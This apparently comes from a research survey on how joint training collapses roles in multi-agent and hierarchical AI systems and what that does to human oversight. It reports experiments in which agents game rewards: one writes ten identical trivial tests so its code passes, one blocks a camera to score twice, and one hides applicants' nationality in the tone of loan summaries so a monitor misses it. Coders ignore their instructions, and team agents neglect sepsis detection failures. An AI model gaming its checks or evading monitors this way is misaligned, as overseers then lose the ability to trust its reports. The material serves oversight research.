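| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rewards from an untrained rubric writer | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rewards from a trained rubric writer | 74.8% | 60.3% |
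| The same, plus the delegation reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |
| Trained rubric writer, but rubric scores not used as rewards | 72.5% | 45.6% |

Training the rubric writer helped on both tests when its scores served as rewards. The delegation reward helped only on TextWorld-Sync, mostly on the hardest tasks, where success rose from 5.4% to 22.9%. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between subtasks, which make how the work is split more important.

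When they also rewarded the rubric writer for spreading scores widely, in addition to ranking attempts correctly, success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A wide spread doesn't mean that better attempts get higher scores, so this result supports using verified outcomes. But none of these comparisons trains the rubric writer on the task reward, so they don't directly test the claim that writer and solver would inflate scores together.

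The full method needed about 36,000 calls to the external judge on TextWorld-Sync, compared with 148,000 for Recursive Agent Optimization. But the rubric training needs several attempts from the same starting point, so the system must copy the environment mid-task, which is easy in a text game and much harder on a live website. The experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the solver might still learn to exploit its own grader.

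### Keeping the team reward but filtering the blame

Wu and colleagues use a judge more sparingly. Their orchestrator and subagents share weights and learn together, and the only reward is for a correct final answer. A judge labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines whether the subagent shares in the team's success or failure:

| Judge's label | Subagent's credit if the team's advantage is +1 | Subagent's credit if it is −1 |
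|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The system then scales these values so that runs with many subagents don't dominate training. A helpful report never earns credit in a failed run, so subagents can't gain from a favorable judgment unless the team also succeeds. If the judge is less than 80% confident, the report counts as neutral. Judging errors can therefore remove a deserved reward or penalty but can't reverse it.

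On BrowseComp, this filter raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over joint training that gave every agent the same credit. It also cut the number of critical steps by 24.5%, although the reward didn't include speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports may save the orchestrator from repeating searches. Less repetition would be a better division of labor, but the drop in steps could have other causes.

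The approach still requires the correct answer, which the judge sees along with the subagent's instructions, report and search results. Judging intermediate work can also fail badly, as it did when Zhang and colleagues scored each reasoning step of their math team. FoldGRPO's check is easier, because the judge assesses only whether a branch kept to its subtask. But a subagent can follow its instructions exactly and still contribute nothing useful.

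## How can one tell whether the roles are real when the task score rises?

Roles are real if each part does its assigned job and the result depends on that work. The task score measures neither condition. ReMA's trained team outscored the untrained version even though the worker's influence had fallen almost to zero. Zhang points out that the final outcome can't show whether an orchestrator was right to create a subagent. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey explicitly estimates how much a single message changed the result.

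Counting which part did what is the weakest test of whether the roles are real. Checking each part's output is stronger, and changing one part to see what happens is the strongest.

### Counting who does what

An average *option length* close to one step clearly shows that most options end after a single step. A high average is only weak evidence that the roles are real, since the agents with the longest options in the four-room grid also took the longest paths.

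The *entropy of worker use* detects a dominant worker:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is worker $i$'s share of the steps. With four workers, $H$ is 2 bits if all work equally and 0 if one does everything. In Chunduru and Precup's example, $H$ is 0.53 bits for option-critic, which relied mostly on one option, and 1.81 bits for the agent with masks. The effective number of workers is $2^H$, or about 1.4 and 3.5 in these two cases.

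The *share of tokens or steps at each level* can show that a manager is doing too much, as the growing main thread did in Context-Folding. But a worker can produce a large share of the tokens without contributing anything, for example by copying out the manager's draft at length.

### Comparing the split with a known correct one

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built tasks for which they knew the right division of labor. Each input came with a label for the rule that applied. For example, one rule might add two numbers and another multiply them. The networks had as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule. The researchers trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules.

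They measured collapse and specialization separately. Two of their measures are

$$C = 1 - N \min_m p(m), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log_2 N}$$

$N$ is the number of modules, $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of use, and $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between the module and the rule, in bits. Lower is better for both. With four equally common rules, they work out as follows:

| How the system assigns inputs | Collapse $C$ | Lack of specialization $S$ |
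|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| Everything to one module | 1 | 1 |
| Two rules each to two modules, none to the others | 1 | 0.5 |

Random assignment passes the collapse test and fails the specialization test.

Networks with the correct assignment built in usually performed best, with a clear advantage when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment specialized better than chance but far from perfectly, and both measures got worse as the number of rules grew. They only slightly outperformed a single undivided network. So even where the right split would have improved the score, training on the task alone didn't produce it.

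Real tasks rarely come with a known correct division of labor, and separate parts don't guarantee separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studied networks made of two halves. The halves specialized strongly only when they had fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them.

### Checking each part's output

Neural module networks answer a question by running a program made of named modules. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, the program finds the dogs, filters out those that aren't black, and compares the two counts. The program resembles a manager's plan, with the modules as workers.

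*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module performed the operation it was named after. Annotators marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples from NLVR2, a set of statements about pairs of photographs. The network received the correct program, so any errors came from the modules. The faithfulness score ranges from 0 to 1, but the highest possible score here was 0.89 because the network could only choose among image regions proposed by a separate system.

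| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with irrelevant words hidden as well | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network had the least faithful modules. Its counting module had access to the image features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. A restricted version received only the regions that earlier modules had selected and how those regions overlapped. Pretraining on labeled examples taught the finding and filtering modules their jobs. When a question was about red cars, hiding the word "red" from the module that should find all cars prevented it from using that information.

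Subramanian and colleagues also tested questions about text and measured the error in the modules' outputs. Extra training on intermediate results cut this error from 11.2 to 6.5, while the task score barely changed, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a separate test, where the network learned from questions about maximums and then answered questions about minimums, the extra training raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, however, more faithful networks did not generalize better.

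A module can also score low on faithfulness because it lacks skill. The finding module scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are small and rare in the data. And a correct output doesn't prove that the next module uses it.

### Changing one part

An intervention changes one part of a trained system and leaves the rest alone. Deleting a handoff tests whether the receiver needs it. Shuffling handoffs between tasks keeps their usual form but makes the content wrong, which tests whether the receiver uses the content. Shuffling can't test this if all the tasks call for the same instruction.

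Giving the manager a wrong goal tests whether the worker depends on the manager for the goal. In the T-shaped maze, one could set the manager's goal to the left when the real goal is on the right. If the agent still turns right, the worker is getting the goal from somewhere else. If it turns left, the manager controls the outcome, but it may do so by specifying every action.

Replacing or swapping workers tests whether they have different skills. Suppose a manager sends 100 math tasks to worker A and 100 writing tasks to worker B. Use is perfectly balanced, and the specialization measure is also perfect because the type of task determines the worker. Three very different teams could produce this record:

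| Team | Normal score | Workers swapped | Workers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Two useful copies | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Two idle workers | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Swapping the two workers doesn't change the task score if they are copies of each other or if they are idle. Removing both workers distinguishes the two cases, because the score falls without the copies but not without the idle workers, whose manager was already solving the tasks alone.

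The manager's choices can be tested in a similar way. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that runs the same layers eight times and can choose different experts on each pass. When the model was forced to keep the experts it had chosen on the first pass, accuracy fell on all six tasks tested. The later choices therefore mattered, though this doesn't show which skills the experts had.

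Redundancy can make a useful worker look idle. Suppose two workers search independently for a document, each finds it 90% of the time, and the team needs only one copy. Together they succeed 99% of the time. Removing either worker lowers the success rate only to 90%, but removing both lowers it to zero. Tests should therefore remove groups of workers as well as single ones.

The problem may be worse in larger models. *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) describes networks with several parallel streams of computation. Removing one stream changed the predictions by an average of 0.224 bits in the medium model but only 0.078 bits in the large one, as influence spread across more streams.

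### Readable concepts with extra information

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) studies networks with a handoff that people can read. The first part predicts concepts such as bone spurs, and the second part uses only those predictions to estimate the severity of arthritis. In *independent training*, each part learns separately from correct labels. In *joint training*, both parts minimize one combined loss:

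$$\lambda L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{task}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy counts. Both methods gave similar task error, so the score didn't distinguish them. But joint training lets the second part shape the concept predictions to suit the task, so they can carry information that isn't in their labels. Researchers call this *leakage*.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* with two concepts and a task whose answer is yes if at least one is present. With a small $\lambda$ of 0.01, the predictions for the first concept were closer to the task's answers than to the concept.

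A made-up set of predictions shows how this can happen:

| Concepts present | Prediction for the first concept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | No |
| Only the second | 0.4 | Yes |
| The first, with or without the second | 0.9 | Yes |

Every prediction is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but its unrounded value is enough to determine the answer. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the true first concept carries 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the unrounded predictions carry 0.81. Parisini and colleagues define leakage as this excess, which is 0.5 bits here.

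Correcting a concept can expose the leak. When only the second concept is present, a person might change 0.4 to the true value of 0. If the second part relies on this number alone, the correction changes its answer from a correct yes to an incorrect no. In the researchers' experiments, leakage scores strongly predicted how models performed after such corrections.

Training the parts independently and rounding the concepts prevent this kind of leakage, but they don't guarantee that a concept means what its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) mapped which pixels influenced the concept "wing pattern" in photographs of birds. In both the joint and the independent model, the whole bird influenced the concept, not just the wing.

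### Messages that only the partner understands

The same problem can affect ordinary sentences. In studies of *language drift*, researchers typically train two agents on human text and then train them further to complete a task together. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) did this with two translation systems, the first passing its output to the second in an intermediate language. Policy gradient training on the final result caused the intermediate language to drift dramatically.

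*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. In pragmatic drift, people understand a message differently than the speaking agent assumes. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) considers this kind the most severe and traces it to speaker and listener adapting to each other. A speaker could write "the red car" whenever the target picture shows a dog, and the pair would still succeed if the listener had learned to pick the dog.

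Replacing the listener can reveal such a private code. Suppose the usual partner picks the correct picture out of two 95% of the time, but an outsider given the same messages is right only 50% of the time, which is chance. If the outsider reaches 90% with descriptions written by people, a lack of skill can't explain the gap between it and the usual partner. Checking the messages for grammar and fluency would not reveal the code.

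In one remedy from the 2020 study, a fixed, pretrained language model proposed the sentences, and task training affected only the choice among them. This reduced drift and gave the best results with human listeners. These experiments predate current language-model teams, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is now.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a 27-million-parameter network (HRM) with a slow high-level module for planning and a fast low-level module for details. The modules update each other in turn, and the network repeats this process up to 16 times to refine its answer. HRM scored 41% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. Its developers presented the result as a success for hierarchical structure.

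ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that explanation in 2025. Researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The replacement came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without tuning, and HRM's extra computation may explain part of the gap. Repeated refinement mattered much more. One round added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

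Other results support this. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the high-level module and doubled the number of layers in the low-level module. The new network performed about as well as the original and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has a single network of about 7 million parameters, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

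All these comparisons involve training a new network without the hierarchy. They show that HRM's score didn't require two levels, but they can't show what the levels do in the original network; that requires testing the original network itself. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports both kinds of test. A recurrent transformer without levels solved 51.4% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a single-pass transformer solved almost none.

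They then changed the internal states of trained HRMs, either setting a state to zero or replacing it with the state from another puzzle. The table shows the change in percentage points, measured by correct cells in Sudoku and valid paths in mazes:

| Intervention | Sudoku, high level | Sudoku, low level | Maze, high level | Maze, low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
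| Deleted at one step, largest drop | −26.0 | −1.0 or less | −38.5 | −4.5 or less |
| Swapped at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, the high-level state held the developing solution, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle moved the output toward that puzzle's answer. In mazes, the low-level state held the developing path, and the high-level state mattered mainly at the end. The two levels had different functions, but those functions depended on the task rather than on the levels' names.

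The maze results also show that deletion can miss a state that the network uses. Deleting the low-level state at a single step did little damage, perhaps because the network could rebuild it from the other state. Swapping in the state from another maze did more damage, because it gave the network wrong information. A large drop in performance after a swap therefore shows that the network uses the state, even if it could solve the task without it. Deletion can also exaggerate a state's importance, because a state of all zeros may be unlike any that occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from that.

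The choice of score also matters. Deleting the high-level state at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points but the share of correct maze cells by only 0.8 points, because most cells are walls or floor that the network merely copies.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers for reading information from a network's internal state. Probes could detect a repeated digit in a Sudoku row with about 88% accuracy from either level. But removing the direction a probe relied on had no more effect than removing a random one. Information can be easy to read from a level even if the network doesn't use it in that form.

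Huang and colleagues compared two language models, each with 730 million parameters and the same computation and training data. One had separate high-level and low-level states, and the other had a single state. The two-level model scored more than one point higher on three of ten benchmarks and more than one point lower on three others. The largest difference was on MATH500, where its accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 29.2% for the single-state model. Both levels used the same layers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from separate modules. The researchers also haven't yet repeated the comparison with other random seeds.

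## What does this mean for the oversight of language-model pipelines?

Some oversight of language-model teams depends on the division of labor. For example, a person approves the plan before work starts, a second model checks each subtask, or someone reads the final report instead of the full record. Each of these checks covers one handoff. If joint training moves the decisions elsewhere, the same checks can catch far fewer problems, even when done just as carefully.

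Suppose a team makes 100 serious errors in a year, 60 of them are visible in its plans, and the overseer stops 80% of the visible ones, or 48. If training moves most decisions out of the plans, so that only 5 errors are visible there, the same overseer stops 4. The log would contain fewer objections to plans, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

This is an inference from the collapse experiments, which measured scores, message lengths and influence, but not how many errors a human reader missed.

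### One pipeline, five kinds of collapse

In an example pipeline, three language models work as planner, coder and reviewer to add a password-reset feature to a website. A person reads the plan before coding starts and the reviewer's report before release. The models were trained together on one outcome reward, which they receive if the finished code passes a set of automatic tests.

| What training did | What the overseer sees | Where the outcome is decided |
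|---|---|---|
| The planner dictates every edit (one-step options) | Hundreds of small instructions and no overall plan | In the sequence of edits |
| The planner writes the code and the coder copies it (idle worker) | A very long plan and code that matches it exactly | In the plan |
| The coder does everything (dominant worker) | A plan that restates the request, then a short approval | In the code |
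| The coder ignores its instructions | A sensible plan in which reset links expire after an hour | In the code, where the links never expire |
| The reviewer approves everything (idle worker) | A favorable report on every version | In the code |

Oversight suffers least when the planner writes all the code, because a person who reads the whole plan sees everything that matters. But the coder then only copies the plan, so its output no longer provides an independent check.

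The coder that ignores its instructions is probably the worst case. The plan contains no error, and if the automatic tests don't check when links expire, the score doesn't fall either. Reading the code would expose the problem, but the overseer reads plans and reports to avoid reading the code.

### Supervising steps or results

One response is to reward the steps themselves. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) contrasts process-based systems, which people build from subtasks they understand and supervise step by step, with outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from final results.

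Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), a version of the same essay, describes how the first kind can turn into the second. Designers start by dividing the work into meaningful parts, then train every part to raise one overall score. The score improves, but soon nobody can interpret the parts on their own. The essay's example of an outcome-based design is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks predicts the next state, as a model of the world would, but all its networks learn together to maximize reward, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognize.

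The essay is an argument, not an experiment. It also concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on grade-school math. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Each method generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a second model that scores solutions:

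| Training | How the method chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
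| Imitation, then reward for final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reward for good steps | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When solutions were chosen the same way, models rewarded only for final answers got nearly as many right as models trained by imitation, but the reasoning behind their right answers was faulty much more often. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed most of the difference.

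The fifth row complicates this, because a model that had first imitated human solutions kept its reasoning mostly sound when it then trained on final answers, at least over the few rounds in this study. Even a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the answer labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to their dataset. The error rates for steps are also rough. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

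Step supervision doesn't have to lower the score. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that it did significantly better than outcome supervision on a set of harder math problems, even when judged by outcomes. But it requires human labor. Annotators had to check 1,560 complete solutions for the reward model trained on steps.

### Judging a book summary in parts

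Math solutions are short enough to check in full, but checking a summary of a novel is expensive because a person would normally have to read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) supervised the steps of this task instead. They estimate that collecting data by having people read the whole novel would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

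A fixed program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People compared pairs of summaries at individual points in this tree, judging each one only against the text the model had received. Training treated every summary as a separate task, so the model got no reward for writing passage summaries that made the book summary look better.

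For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were far worse than summaries written by people. An overseer could often trace an isolated claim in a summary back through the tree to the original passage.

The split also caused errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Such errors add up from level to level, and whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the separate subtasks. Training on the entire tree worked no better than training on its first branch, and the last model Wu and colleagues trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

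The study shows that people can supervise a long task in parts. It is weaker evidence that supervising this way preserves the intended division of labor, because a program fixed the split in advance and nobody trained a comparison model with a shared reward.

### Cutting the reward between steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made that comparison with two-step tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and all later ones. MONA credits it only with

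$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the step's immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what happens next.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so it did part of the reviewer's job as well as the coder's. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model's reward for code that passed its own tests counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

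Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn the full correctness reward of 0.1, and the code passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the first step earns a reward of 1.1 with easy tests and 0.7 with thorough ones. Under MONA, it earns 0.1 either way. MONA therefore removes the incentive to write easy tests but adds none to write thorough ones.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found the shortcut. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Each test was correct, so an overseer who judged the tests one at a time would have accepted them all. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

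Each agent used one model for both steps, so cutting the reward was enough here without separate weights. But MONA can't prevent a shortcut that fits into a single step. For example, the agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

### How the final reward changes the text in between

In the second experiment, a model wrote a readable summary of a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor read each summary and penalized any mention of nationality.

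Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score an agent could get without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher than that, but the monitor found almost nothing to penalize.

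The agent had conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, it mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". The researchers confirmed the effect by changing the nationality in many applications, which greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score. The agent trained with MONA scored close to 0.4 with or without the change.

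The reward for the decision, not the monitor, drove the agent to hide the information in the summary. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it for doing so, and the agent still hid nationality in the tone.

Separating the writer from the decision-maker didn't help by itself. In another version, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the writer earned approval based on that decision. The writer quickly learned to influence that model through tone. Freezing a reviewer therefore doesn't protect a handoff if the writer is still rewarded for the reviewer's decisions.

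A frozen model was also given the ordinary agent's summaries to test how private the signal was. Early in training, it could use the tone almost as well as the agent. Later the agent did much better, so its two steps had adapted to each other. But the agent trained with MONA ended up with a similar lead for a harmless reason, because that agent wrote neutral summaries and had learned to judge them well. Only changing the nationality, not replacing the reader, could distinguish these two cases.

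### What the restriction costs

A step that earns no reward for later results can't learn from them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can still find the best policy if the overseer's judgment is ideal. With ordinary judgment, the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but propose it for much more capable ones.

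They also used a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original study's released data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

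Real overseers are imperfect, so Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and usually failed the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may have failed mostly because it trained too little. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera first.

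Applying MONA to the password-reset team would mean rewarding the planner when a reader finds its plan promising, before any code exists. The planner would then have no incentive to include hidden instructions that only the coder understands, though it could still gain reward by writing plans that look better than they are.

### When the argument doesn't apply

Many teams of agents are never trained together, because their designers write a prompt for each role and use an existing model. Zhang found that Kimi's agent swarm, which had up to 100 subagents in its first version, is the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes teams of agents but doesn't disclose whether the companies trained the coordination, so users can't tell from it whether collapse through joint training is a risk for them. Relying on prompts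 alone doesn't rule out every form of collapse, since Malenfant's agents lost a useful handoff when an optimizer rewrote only their prompt.

Collapse can also make oversight easier. If one agent does all the work, an overseer may have only one transcript to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In Context-Folding, for example, the main thread keeps only summaries of the branches, so someone who reads only that thread sees less of the work when the agent delegates well than when it does too much in the main thread.

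But the benefit depends on someone reading the transcript and on the transcript showing the reasons for the decision. The loan summaries were short and readable, but their wording hid the deciding factor from the monitor.

Finally, many roles have nothing to do with oversight. Kimi's subagents save time by working in parallel, and Lyu and colleagues describe subagents that give each subproblem a fresh context. If nobody relied on such a role as a check, its collapse may waste time or memory without making the system harder to oversee.

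### Teams that fail without joint training

A team can also neglect a problem even when its roles are intact. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. The agents in each team used the same Claude model with different prompts and had no training as a team.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost \$4,000 per patient and discharge \$500. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below \$1,000. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. That raised the average cost to at least \$1,445, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety requirement and meeting the cost limit.

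With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on the other.

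The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in a team kept to their own modules and were less likely to run the complete program on real data. When they saw it miss patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, other coders or the manager, and even when their instructions stressed the safety of the whole system. Making one coder responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable fix combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. For the sepsis task, averaged over the five models, the results were:

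| Setup | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The last column shows a statistical association, because the researchers assigned the setups but not the agents' behavior. In the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the news result.

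This failure can look to an overseer like an idle reviewer, because reports are favorable and a serious problem gets through. But joint training didn't cause it, so changing the reward doesn't address the cause. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole result may help. An overseer could measure how much of a problem joint training caused by running the same team with the same prompts before and after training.

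### What to record and test

The evidence supports having developers record which roles they trained together, which they froze, whether the roles share weights, and what they rewarded each role for. Without this record, an overseer can't tell whether a model learned to write clear plans or to write whatever made the final tests pass.

Developers shouldn't train an evaluator on the same reward as the models it reviews. The agent that wrote ten identical tests shows what can happen when a system earns reward for passing its own checks. Lyu and colleagues trained their rubric writer on outside evidence for a similar reason. Based on the loan experiment, the models under review also shouldn't earn reward for the evaluator's verdict on the final result. That is harder to arrange, because models that never learn from their results may perform worse. Developers who do use such a reward need another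 check that plays no part in training.

Intervention tests can supply that check. In the password-reset team, an overseer could change the expiry time in the plan from one hour to one day and see whether the code changes. The overseer could also put a known error into the code and see whether the reviewer reports it. Developers should repeat such tests after each training run, because earlier results can become outdated. In the loan experiment, an outside reader could use the hidden signal early in training but later fell well behind the agent, even though the agent's summaries kept the same format and largely the same content.
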